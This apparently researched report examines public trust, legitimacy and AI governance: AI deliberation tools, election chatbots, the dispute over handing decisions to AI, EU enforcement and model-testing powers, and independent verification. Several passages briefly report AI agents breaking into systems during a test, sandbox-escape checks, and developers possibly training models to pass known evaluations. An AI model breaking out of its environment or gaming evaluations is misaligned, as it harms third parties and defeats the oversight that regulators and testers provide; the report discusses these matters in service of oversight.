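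People who agree on the facts can still disagree about what their society should do. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024), a study mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, tested whether AI could help with such disagreements. Small groups of Britons privately wrote down their opinions on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. The AI drafted several statements that the group might agree on, predicted how each member would rank them, and used the predicted rankings as votes to choose one. Members then criticised the statement, and the AI revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided than they began.

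That lead is modest, and the mediators were not professionals. The participants had also agreed to the procedure, and no law or budget depended on the outcome. The experiment best supports the conclusion that AI could make a citizens' assembly cheaper and perhaps fairer. Somebody would still have to choose the question, invite the participants and persuade everyone else to accept the result.

Voter guides raise the same problem. In *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026), 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas tried a chatbot that drew its answers from a selected set of sources. They rated its information as trustworthy and unbiased, and they reported warmer feelings towards the other party's supporters. Velez also thinks election chatbots should ideally use a curated and verified database. Curated sources might be the most promising way to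 give people on both sides the same answer, but once enough people relied on the guide, its curators would face the same suspicion as any election office.

### Someone to hold responsible

Many people who trust chatbots don't trust the companies behind them, yet those companies can change a chatbot overnight. Around 2 February 2026, in the middle of States United's study, Google's AI search feature began answering many election questions with only a list of links instead of about 225 words of text. Before the change, 55.6% of its answers mentioned the state's official election website. Afterwards none did, because there was no text to mention it in. The lists contained more links than before, so users had as much material but less help judging it.

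Questions on other subjects apparently still got written summaries. When States United asked Google AI why its output had changed, its answer listed accuracy, publishers' concerns and making search easier to monetise. A chatbot has no reliable information about its maker's motives, so that explanation is weak evidence. More importantly, nobody outside Google had any say, so a voter who had come to depend on the summaries couldn't object before the change or appeal afterwards.

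States United points out that election offices have a legal responsibility for what they publish that no other kind of source has. The office that announces a deadline also enforces it. If a chatbot gives the wrong deadline, the voter misses the election and the company probably faces no consequences, even if it cares about the error.

Courts can sometimes make somebody pay for a chatbot's mistakes. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that idea. But the passenger won because the airline had sold him a ticket and a tribunal could enforce the ruling. A person who asks a free chatbot about a vaccine has a much less clear claim, and would still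 need a court they trusted.

Institutions also often fail to hold people responsible. Iceland convicted one former minister over its banking crash but gave him no punishment, and Dutch voters re-elected the prime minister who had resigned over the benefits scandal. Still, the Icelandic inquiry could name the negligent officials, and the Dutch parents knew which authority owed them money. Citizens who know whom to blame can press for consequences, even where these are rare. If a chatbot misleads a million users, each in a slightly different way, they may never find out that they share a complaint.

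### Decisions that bind

Advice doesn't bind anyone. A chatbot can tell a user that an AI model seems dangerous, but it can't order the developer to withdraw it. An AI can make binding decisions only if a government delegates them to it, and then people have to trust both the government and the AI.

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* reports an experiment on how people react when governments use AI. The researchers published their predictions and analysis plan before collecting data. About 1,200 Britons each read three short descriptions of government work: handling taxes, approving welfare benefits and assessing the risk of releasing defendants on bail. In some descriptions, human officials did the work as they do now. In others, AI did routine parts of it, with advantages such as greater efficiency. The rest described the same advantages and added a paragraph about one of three risks: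 that the government would become unable to manage without AI, that nobody could properly challenge the AI's decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

| What people read | Trust in government (1–7) | Feeling of losing control (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI does routine work, with benefits | 3.71 | About 4.5 |
| AI benefits, plus dependence on AI | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |
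| AI benefits, plus decisions hard to challenge | Below 3.21 | 5.36 |
| AI benefits, plus decisions hard to understand | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |

Reading about the benefits of AI raised trust by half a point, but average trust stayed below the middle of the scale and people felt less in control. Reading about any of the risks as well pushed trust below that in human officials and made the feeling of losing control much stronger. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of those who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI. A government that speeds up its services with AI may gain some trust at first, use more AI as a result, and then lose that trust when people notice that they can't question a decision or go back to the old way. The study calls this danger "failure by success".

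The gain in trust may partly reflect how it was measured. One of the two trust questions asked whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", and people who had just read that AI made the work more efficient were likely to agree with at least the "quick" part. The design may also have contributed to the negative results, because no version added a paragraph about the risks of human officials, who can also be hard to understand or challenge. The Dutch parents who received mostly blacked-out case files faced this problem with people as well as with a risk-scoring model. A fair comparison would weigh the faults of an AI system against those of the officials it replaces, and people in a country with corrupt officials might well prefer the AI.

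Participants in the experiment also spent only about half a minute reading a description, and most have probably never knowingly received a decision from a government AI system. Attitudes could soften as people get used to such systems, as they did with online banking, or harden after the first scandal. Even so, the experiment suggests that handing decisions to a neutral-seeming machine is risky for a distrusted government. It may win some trust, but people are likely to withdraw that trust once they hear about the risks.

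### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about how much decision-making people should ever hand over to AI. Citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely give authority to superintelligent systems. The article also listed past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In a February interview, Amodei said society would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". His 2024 essay described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

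Supporters of handing decisions to AI argue that if it can be shown to prevent more deaths than people can, refusing to use it becomes irrational or even unethical. They usually give the example of self-driving cars, saying people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars crash less often than human drivers. The same reasoning could apply to a hospital's choice of treatment or the timing of an evacuation.

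Opponents worry that each transfer of power to AI may look reasonable by itself, but that together these transfers leave people unable to take the power back. The British participants who read about dependence on AI reacted to much the same worry. Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that people should keep their agency over the future. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a New York Times event.

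Amodei rejected Axios's account of his views as absurd. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that people shouldn't give up governing themselves for more efficiency or security. In his view, the report confused AI governing society with AI completing a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, writing software or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of using phrases like "human control and agency" as slogans while building the same kinds of products. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with Amodei (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times's *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

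Amodei and Altman have stated similar positions on whether AI should govern. These executives all have commercial reasons to sound careful while selling systems that act on their own, so their statements are weak evidence of what their companies will do. The remaining disagreement is about which decisions count as tasks, and the example of the self-driving car doesn't help much with that. People agree on what a crash is and can count crashes, so they can check whether the machine does better. But they don't agree on what makes a tax system good or a bail decision fair, and courts and parliaments exist partly to decide such questions.

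Amodei's distinction between a task and governing is clear for developing a cancer drug but much less clear in public administration. Deciding whether a family qualifies for childcare benefits is a task with a beginning and an end, but it is also a use of state power over that family. If a government automates thousands of such decisions, AI could end up doing much of the governing without anyone having voted to give it power.

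## Can a government that people distrust still regulate AI legitimately?

Amodei answered the critics by saying that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. But in the United States, only 17% of adults trust the government those processes produce. According to one argument, such a government can't regulate AI legitimately until it rebuilds trust, because rules work only if people obey and help enforce them, and people do that only for a government they trust.

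Earlier research gives this argument some support. Kelly (2025), in *Political distrust and preferences for regime type*, reviews studies in which people who distrust the authorities are less likely to obey the law, report crimes or follow pandemic health rules. They also vote less, which weakens a government's claim to speak for the country. But these findings are mostly correlations, and a government might earn obedience in some other way.

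### Why people obey rules

*Why People Obey the Law* (Tyler, 2006) concludes that people obey the law mainly because they consider it legitimate, and much less because they fear punishment. Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago and spoke to about half of them again a year later. The most important source of legitimacy is procedural justice, meaning that officials listen, apply the rules neutrally, explain their decisions and treat people with respect. In *The Role of Procedural Justice and Legitimacy*, Sunshine and Tyler compared how New Yorkers' support for the police was affected by legitimacy, the risk of getting caught, the police's success against crime and the fair distribution of police services. Legitimacy strongly influenced support, and it depended mainly on whether people thought the police followed fair procedures.

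These findings support the idea that regulation needs legitimacy, but they undermine the advice to rebuild trust before regulating. An authority can start treating people fairly while they still distrust it. For example, a defendant who expects the worst from a court may accept losing if the judge listens and explains the ruling.

Researchers in this tradition usually define legitimacy to include both trust in the authority and a felt duty to obey it, so their surveys can't show whether the duty would survive without the trust. People who already like the police may also describe the same procedures as fairer. And most of the evidence comes from dealings with police officers and judges, but few people would ever meet an AI regulator. Most would judge its fairness from the news, and often from politicians with a stake in how it is seen.

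People may obey laws because of social norms, moral values or a felt duty to obey, but coercion matters too. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer thinks that legal theorists underrate it, as Tyler (2016) discusses in *Understanding the Force of Law*. Coercion probably matters more for AI than for most laws, because the main rules apply to a few large companies that want to keep selling their products. According to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), Google agreed to follow official EU guidance on AI while warning that the guidance could slow Europe down. Chatham House expects most companies to complain and then comply.

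A distrusted government can therefore make developers obey, but it can't force engineers and nurses to report incidents.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The advice to rebuild trust may also have the wrong aim. O'Neill calls the aim of having more trust "misconceived" in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*. In the lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill explains that trust helps the people who give it only if they place it well. Investors lost billions by trusting the fraudster Bernard Madoff, while some parents left their children at risk by distrusting the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. A government should therefore try to be trustworthy, give people the means to judge whether it is, and let them decide whether to trust it.

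A publicity campaign can't make a distrusted government's AI regulation legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people may be unable to make themselves trust someone without evidence that the person deserves it. A government that has such evidence can publish it, but if it has none, a successful campaign would mislead people. The campaign might not achieve much anyway, since raising trust barely changed support for redistribution in Peyton's and Devine's experiments.

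O'Neill thinks systems of accountability, such as audits and inspections, should give officials a reason to behave well and give non-experts evidence they can use. Many fail to provide usable evidence because the full reports are too technical and the simple rankings are misleading. Some also distort behaviour. *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002) includes the example of schools that have a reason to choose easier exams because officials rank them by results. An AI developer that could choose its own safety tests would have the same incentive to choose easier ones.

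O'Neill also points out that as accountability grew in Britain over two or three decades, polls showed falling trust. This is weak evidence against accountability, because trust might have fallen further without it. She doubts those polls because people still rely on institutions they say they distrust, but she accepts that reliance is poor evidence of trust where people have no alternative, as with a single national regulator.

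O'Neill's account is hard for an AI regulator to apply in practice, because some evidence about dangerous models has to stay secret and she says that no system of checks can completely remove the need for trust. Her advice also covers what a government should work towards, but not whether it may regulate before people trust it, which depends on what makes authority legitimate.

### Input, throughput and output

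The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation and the government's responsiveness to them, from output legitimacy, which comes from policies that solve problems. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on the governing process between input and output, including whether officials are accountable, work openly and consult widely.

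Good results can arguably make up for little participation, and vice versa. But Schmidt and Wood (2019) argue in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* that a good process can't make up for a lack of either, while a bad process can cast doubt on both. Their theory still depends partly on trust, which they include among the conditions of a good process because officials generally need to convince the people they deal with that they act with integrity.

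The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models show how the three kinds differ. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply, and the Act still binds companies that don't sign it.

The Act's input legitimacy is fairly good. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, passed it by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024, and ministers from the member states' governments also approved it. But *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020) lists high turnout and lively public debate among the conditions for input legitimacy, and only about half of eligible voters voted in the European election of June 2024. Few of them probably chose a candidate for their views on AI.

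Throughput is more controversial. The European Commission describes the drafting of the Code as inclusive and transparent, with independent experts in charge and participants free to comment at meetings or in writing. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, but the European Partnership for Democracy says that only 11% of participants represented civil society, while nearly half came from industry. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accuses the Commission of meeting privately with a few leading American companies and showing them the latest draft before anyone else. Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports a similar complaint by two campaign groups.

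Chatham House defends the process as a useful model for democratic decisions about AI, but acknowledges complaints that the pace and technical content kept some groups out. Developers had to be consulted at length because they know the most about their models. Showing them a draft that others couldn't see is much harder to defend, and the Commission could easily have avoided this by publishing the draft.

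It's too early to judge the results of the EU's AI rules. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the summer's break-ins by AI agents as the first test of enforcement. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents, according to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could begin in December. Even a large fine would show only that the Commission can punish a company, not that the rules prevent rare disasters.

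It is risky for an AI regulator to rest its authority on results. De Jongh and Theuns (2017), in *Democratic legitimacy, desirability and deficit in EU governance*, object to output legitimacy altogether, because good performance makes a government desirable without giving it a right to rule. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, similarly argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy if people asked who had given it the power to decide. If results were enough, a company with a good safety record would have as strong a claim as a parliament to write the rules.

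### Can distrust be good for democracy?

Democracies have always relied on some distrust. The political theorist Mark Warren notes that liberal democracy grew out of distrust of kings and clergy, and that elections, courts and a free press all limit what people in power can do unwatched. He also thinks democracy needs trust, for example between citizens who have to cooperate. In *Counter-Democracy*, the French historian Pierre Rosanvallon describes how citizens organise distrust between elections by watching officials, blocking decisions and putting leaders on trial, in court or in public opinion. He warns that this can turn into a populism that only rejects. Pippa Norris uses the term "critical citizens" for people who hold democratic ideals but are dissatisfied with how their government performs.

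The idea of critical citizens has some recent support. Goldberg, Norton and colleagues (2026), in *Distrust in Leaders, Faith in Rules*, surveyed 1,533 American adults in December 2025 and scored how pessimistic they were about politicians' motives and competence. About 34% of people with low pessimism strongly agreed that political rules should protect people even when the other party is in power, compared with just over 50% of people with high pessimism. More pessimistic people were also more likely to oppose unlimited campaign spending by parties (64% versus 52%). The pattern was similar across parties.

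But people can agree with a rule in a survey without giving anything up. Democrats, who were out of power, were also more likely than Republicans to want such protection (79% to 64%), which suggests that some people value limits mainly when their opponents govern.

Kelly's own results are less reassuring. In the first of three studies, which covered 83 countries over about three decades, support for democracy tended to fall after trust in politicians and parliaments fell. A permanent one-standard-deviation drop in trust was associated with a loss of about 11 points on a 100-point scale of support for democracy, though most of that loss took decades to appear.

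The second study followed individuals, including more than 59,000 Britons between 2016 and 2024. When a person's trust in members of parliament fell, their support for a strong leader who doesn't bother with parliament or elections rose. The change was small. Kelly estimates that someone who went from the most to the least trusting answer on a seven-point scale would move by less than a fifth of a point on the five-point question about a strong leader.

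The third study was an experiment with about 4,800 Americans. Some read a text meant to raise their trust in politicians, some read one meant to lower it, and the rest read an apolitical one. Kelly then asked them about military rule, one-party rule, censorship, the right to vote and similar matters.

| Effect compared with the apolitical text (0–10 scales) | Text meant to raise trust | Text meant to lower trust |
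|---|---|---|
| Political trust | +0.38 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Support for democracy | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Support for authoritarian rule | −0.16 | 0.00 (not significant) |

The text meant to lower trust failed to do so, perhaps because Americans' trust was already so low. The experiment shows that raising trust slightly strengthens support for democracy, but not whether losing trust weakens it. Even that result may partly have another cause, because a text praising politicians could make people more willing to leave power with Congress without changing their view of democracy in general.

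The two American surveys can both be right, since someone may want strict rules for politicians and also be tempted by a leader who would push the politicians aside. The evidence suggests that distrust is useful while people can act on it through courts, elections and journalism, but that prolonged distrust may gradually weaken their attachment to those institutions. In one question, Kelly counts a preference for leaving government decisions to unelected experts as a sign of weaker support for democracy, yet independent experts are the public's favourite choice to regulate AI. A single expert regulator does not threaten democracy if elected politicians set its powers and can change them, but distrust of politicians could make people care less about that condition.

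### If the danger can't wait

Trust may take much longer to rebuild than AI takes to become dangerous. After 17 years, Iceland's parliament had regained only 22 of the 30 points of trust it had lost. A government that waited that long to regulate AI would probably leave several generations of models unregulated.

The best reply is that hurried rules can backfire. Iceland's parliament twice approved terms for repaying the Icesave debt, and voters rejected them both times. An unpopular AI law could similarly be repealed, leaving the country with weaker rules than if the government had waited. Governments also often call things urgent when they want to avoid debate.

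This reply has much more force against rules that ordinary people would have to live with, such as identity checks for using a powerful model, than against testing requirements for a few developers, which most people want anyway. A government could start with the testing requirements and leave the more intrusive measures until it has a record that people can judge. A parliament in a hurry can also require itself to vote on the law again after two or three years, when it will know more about the danger.

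### If the alternative is the companies

If the government doesn't decide how powerful AI systems behave, someone else will. Abiri argues that private companies already govern by setting rules for what billions of people can see and say, and that no political community has given them the authority to do so. Meta set up its Oversight Board, a court-like panel that reviews decisions about what people may post, to make its rule seem fairer. Abiri thinks such a body can improve how a company uses its power but doesn't justify the company having that power. Leaving AI to companies that many people also distrust therefore needs as much justification as regulating it.

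A defender of the companies can reply that customers are free to leave and that companies don't have police forces or prisons. If companies and the government are both untrustworthy, the one with less power over people is the safer choice.

This is a good argument about chatbots, since a dissatisfied user can switch to another. It fails for the dangers that most need regulation, because their victims may never have been customers. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test when the agents broke in, and cancelling a subscription wouldn't protect anyone from an engineered virus. Schneier also expects that people will have no choice but to rely on AI, as they rely on the local police. The argument is still a good reason to give the government only the powers it needs to stop such harm.

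### Emergency powers

Emergency powers are the most difficult case. An AI system might spread across computer networks or help in an attack faster than a parliament can debate it, so someone must be able to order a halt within hours. Without a law on emergencies, a government would probably act anyway by stretching its existing powers. Legislators who write the law before a crisis can decide what counts as an emergency, who may declare one and when it ends.

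The case against such powers is that an untrustworthy government has the most to gain from them. Germany's Weimar constitution let the president suspend basic rights to restore order. After the Reichstag fire in February 1933, President Hindenburg used this power to sign a decree that let Hitler's government arrest its opponents. The decree stayed in force until 1945. An AI law could give a government a similar opportunity. Officials might claim that a model was dangerous in order to shut down a service that the opposition used, or to take control of the model for surveillance. The public might not stop them. Kelly's results suggest that distrust makes people slightly more open to a leader who ignores parliament, so people in a low-trust country may be poor judges of such a move.

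The best reply is to limit the powers, though whether the limits work depends on the details. The US Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to restrain presidents. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, Congress has needed either the president's signature to end an emergency or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. When Congress voted in 2019 to end an emergency declared over the Mexican border, President Trump vetoed the resolution. Presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran every year since 1979.

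South Africa's constitution puts the burden of prolonging a state of emergency on the government. The emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for at most three months at a time. Every extension after the first needs the support of 60% of the members, and courts can rule on whether the emergency is valid.

An AI halt could work the same way, taking effect immediately, going to a judge for review within days and ending automatically unless legislators vote to continue it. The law could also let the government stop a model but not take it over, so officials would gain much less from a false alarm. If the halt had to cover the government's own use of the model, officials would lose access to it too.

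With limits such as a 60% rule, a minority could end a halt that was still needed, and in a divided country the opposition might do so to hurt the government. Legislators therefore have to judge whether abuse or a premature end is the greater danger. Where a government has earned its people's distrust, the greater danger is usually abuse. The limits would not restrain a government that already controls the courts and parliament, but such a government could shut down a model without any law. The limits therefore matter most in countries where judges and legislators are still willing to oppose the government.

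### What a distrusted government owes the people it regulates

If a government can't rely on trust for legitimacy, it has to justify its rules in other ways. It can give reasons people can examine, let them contest its decisions, treat everyone equally and accept limits on its power.

Giving reasons matters because people who don't trust an official can still assess the official's argument. Abiri suggests publishing stable principles and explaining important decisions in short, plain letters. An AI regulator could say which ability of a model worried it, how it tested for that ability and what would change its mind, while withholding details that would help an attacker. Not everybody will read the explanation, but journalists, rival experts and opposition politicians will, and they are the most likely to notice if it makes no sense.

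People need a way to contest decisions because some will be wrong. Abiri wants an impartial review that can correct both the individual outcome and the rule behind it. Developers refused a licence will have lawyers and a strong motive to appeal, but people who might be harmed by a dangerous model the regulator approved usually have neither. If only companies can appeal, nearly all the pressure on the regulator will be to approve more, so the public, or groups acting for them, need the right to challenge approvals.

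Equal treatment means that the rules don't depend on who is in political favour. A developer whose chief executive criticises the president should face the same tests as one whose chief executive donates to the president's party, and so should the government's own AI systems. This matters particularly in the United States, where people trust the government more when their own party holds the presidency. Supporters of the losing party have little reason to accept an AI regulator that can pick its targets. In Goldberg and colleagues' survey, 71% of Americans agreed that political rules should make people feel protected even when the other party is in power.

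Limits on power matter because the other three conditions can fail. An agency may give false reasons, and a court may be slow. An agency that can only test models and delay their release can do less harm in the meantime than one that can also read users' conversations or decide what a model may say about politics.

A government could meet all these conditions even if half the country thought it had no right to regulate AI. It would have normative but not sociological legitimacy, so it could justifiably enforce its rules on developers but would get little voluntary help from the public. The conditions also mostly concern process, which Schmidt and Wood say can't replace participation. A government that gave reasons, heard appeals and treated everybody alike would still lack input legitimacy if voters couldn't remove it.

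## Which designs let people check an AI regulator instead of trusting it?

People who distrust a government will also doubt its promises to give reasons, hear appeals and treat every developer alike. They need verification, a way for outsiders to check whether officials keep those promises. Hardly any citizens will ever examine an AI model themselves, so they have to rely on someone who can, such as a judge, a foreign agency or a rival company's engineers. That helps if people trust the checker more than the regulator, or if deceiving them would require several checkers with different interests to lie at once.

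### A regulator independent of ministers and industry

A parliament creates the agency by law and gives its board fixed terms that outlast an election. Ministers can set its goals, but they can't tell it what to decide about a particular company or dismiss a board member over a decision. Its money comes from a source ministers can't quickly cut, such as a levy on developers. The law also sets limits on its staff owning shares in those companies or leaving to work for them.

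Making a regulator independent gives people who distrust ministers a reason to think that ministers aren't behind its decisions, but it doesn't let them see any more of its work. The Food Standards Agency, which Britain set up after BSE, holds its board meetings in public and has the right to publish its advice to ministers, so journalists can see when ministers ignore it. An AI regulator with the same right could reveal that a minister had refused its request for a halt.

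Central banks have the longest record with this design. From the 1950s to the 1980s, rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, though this may be because countries that dislike inflation are more willing to create such banks. Safety regulators have no such simple measure of success. Independent experts lead in polls, but that doesn't show that people would believe a real regulator run by them.

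Independence also lasts only as long as politicians respect it. The law creating the US Federal Trade Commission let a president remove its members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democratic members without alleging any of these. Industry can weaken an agency less visibly. Iceland's bank regulator was formally separate from the ministries but failed to restrain the banks. An AI agency would have to recruit many of its specialists from the companies it regulates, and a long ban on returning to those companies would deter some of the best candidates.

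The EU has not tried this design. Its AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, is part of the European Commission. The Commission also tries to attract AI investment to Europe and negotiates trade with the United States, home to most of the companies the office regulates. If the office took no action over the summer's break-ins, outsiders couldn't tell whether the evidence was weak or the Commission wanted to protect the trade talks.

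### Outside testers with a legal right of access

The EU has gone further in giving testers access to models. Its procedure starts with documents, which the Commission can request under *Article 91* of the AI Act. Constantin reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October 2026 that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security (including whether models run in environments they can't break out of), outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. In early December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Stanciuc reports that a decision on formal proceedings could slip to January.

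If the documents aren't enough, *Article 92* lets the AI Office test a model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. An alert from the European Commission's scientific panel can also lead to a test. Under Commission rules, the panel's members should be independent of every AI developer and be paid adequately.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how a test works:

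1. The Commission issues a decision that specifies the access it wants and a deadline. It can ask for as much access as the company's own employees have, including the source code, the weights and the servers that run the model.
2. It may make the company switch off its logs, so that the company can't see what the testers try. A developer who knew the questions could train its next model to pass them.
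3. It may appoint outside experts. It has to consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI developer, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months.
4. The developer can object that an expert isn't independent or qualified, and the Commission can end the appointment.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the broad access powers in draft but recommended seven changes (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

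These powers to check developers do little to help the public check the Commission. The regulation doesn't require the Commission to publish test results, or even to disclose that a test took place. Only the developer can challenge the choice of experts, and it is more likely to complain about a strict expert than a lenient one. The rules cover an expert's past contracts and conduct during the appointment, but not a job the expert takes with the developer the following year.

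Voluntary testing has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR had no legal right to carry out the assessment, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had negotiated the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, which the EU's rules don't guarantee.

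Anthropic plans to go further and embed evaluators from several organisations, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams and would report incidents. But a company can withdraw an invitation. A law could combine the two arrangements by giving testers a right of entry and a right to publish their conclusions with a list of what they had to leave out.

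Fathom and others propose that the government license private organisations, called independent verification organisations, to check whether AI models are safe. The government would decide what a safe model has to achieve, and developers would choose a licensed verifier and pay it to check their models. In some versions, developers would get some protection from lawsuits in return. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier that passed dangerous models. Private verifiers could pay salaries that a government can't, and competition might lead to better tests.

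Competition might also reward leniency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues, tested a way to prevent such leniency. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

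An AI law could copy all three changes, but the repeat measurements would be the hardest part. An engineer can measure a chimney again and expect a similar number, but two teams trying to get a model to misbehave may get different results because one was more inventive.

### Corroboration by several bodies

People can also compare what several bodies say, though this helps less if the bodies could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose someone thinks an official warning is equally likely to be genuine or a pretext, and that an outside body would confirm 90% of genuine warnings and 20% of pretexts. One confirmation multiplies the odds that the warning is genuine by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, which raises the probability from 50% to 82%. Three confirmations raise it to 99% if the bodies' errors are independent.

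This assumes that the three bodies make their mistakes independently. If they all read the same file from the same agency, the second and third confirmations add almost nothing, and the probability stays near 82%. If the person thinks friendly governments would back a pretext eight times out of ten, even three independent confirmations raise the probability only to 59%.

A warning about encryption shows how hard it is for outsiders to count the confirmations of a claim. On 2 December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact discovery dates. They said that they had consulted the government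 closely on what to disclose and when, and that there was no immediate threat to the public.

In between, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had confirmed to journalists that the discovery was new and valid, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). But Whitehouse also said that the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and he referred questions about who had made the discovery to the US National Security Agency (NSA).

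So two companies and two governments agreed that the weaknesses were real. The companies are rivals, so the fact that each found weaknesses is some corroboration, although they didn't say whether they had found the same ones, and both benefit from looking capable and responsible. The NSA heard from the companies, and the British heard from the Americans. The British confirmation still counts for a lot if British mathematicians worked through the attack themselves, because whether a mathematical argument is right doesn't depend on who supplies it. Whitehouse's reported remarks don't establish whether they did.

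The official descriptions also differed. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), an article in a small newsletter, compares two American notices from 2 December. Three agencies jointly said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, while a notice the NSA issued alone described the danger to encrypted secrets as significant. Both can be true if only a well-equipped state could exploit the weaknesses. Whitehouse said something similar. But a suspicious reader would have no way to resolve the difference.

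The companies' actions are easier to check than their statements. Both had planned to move their own systems to newer encryption several years from now, but they now plan to do it by the first half of 2027. The earlier move is expensive, which is evidence that they believe their own warning, and outsiders will be able to see much of it happening.

The companies could have offered stronger proof. Someone who can break a cipher can prove it without revealing the method by solving a puzzle that a sceptic sets, though this would show attackers which cipher is weak. A claim that a model can help make a biological weapon has no such test, because the only full demonstration would be to make one.

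Corroboration fails when several bodies repeat one source. In 2003 the United States told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for germ weapons. The claim rested mainly on one informant handled by German intelligence, who admitted in 2011 that he had made it up. To avoid this, an AI regulator would have to give foreign agencies the model itself to test, rather than a summary of its own tests. The EU's aviation agency did its own test flights before it let the 737 MAX fly again, so its approval did not rest only on the FAA's findings.

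### Citizens' assemblies

Testers and foreign agencies can estimate how dangerous a model is, but they have no special authority to decide how much danger people should accept in return for its benefits. A citizens' assembly puts that question to ordinary people. Organisers invite people at random and choose from those who volunteer so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. Members meet over several weekends, hear and question specialists and campaigners from different sides, and vote on recommendations. The government usually promises in advance to respond to each recommendation.

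Ireland's citizens' assembly is the best-known success. In 2017 its 99 members and a chair recommended allowing abortion, which the constitution banned in nearly all cases, and 64% of the votes supported allowing it for any reason. A year later, 66% of voters in a referendum chose to remove the ban. Opinion was already moving that way, so the assembly may have predicted the result more than it caused it. But the government had avoided the subject for years, and the assembly made it easier to hold a vote.

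Elsewhere governments have ignored or weakened the results. President Macron of France promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. In Iceland, a citizens' council drafted a constitution, but parliament let it lapse. A government with little public trust should probably not call an assembly unless it means to follow the recommendations, since failing to do so would confirm people's distrust.

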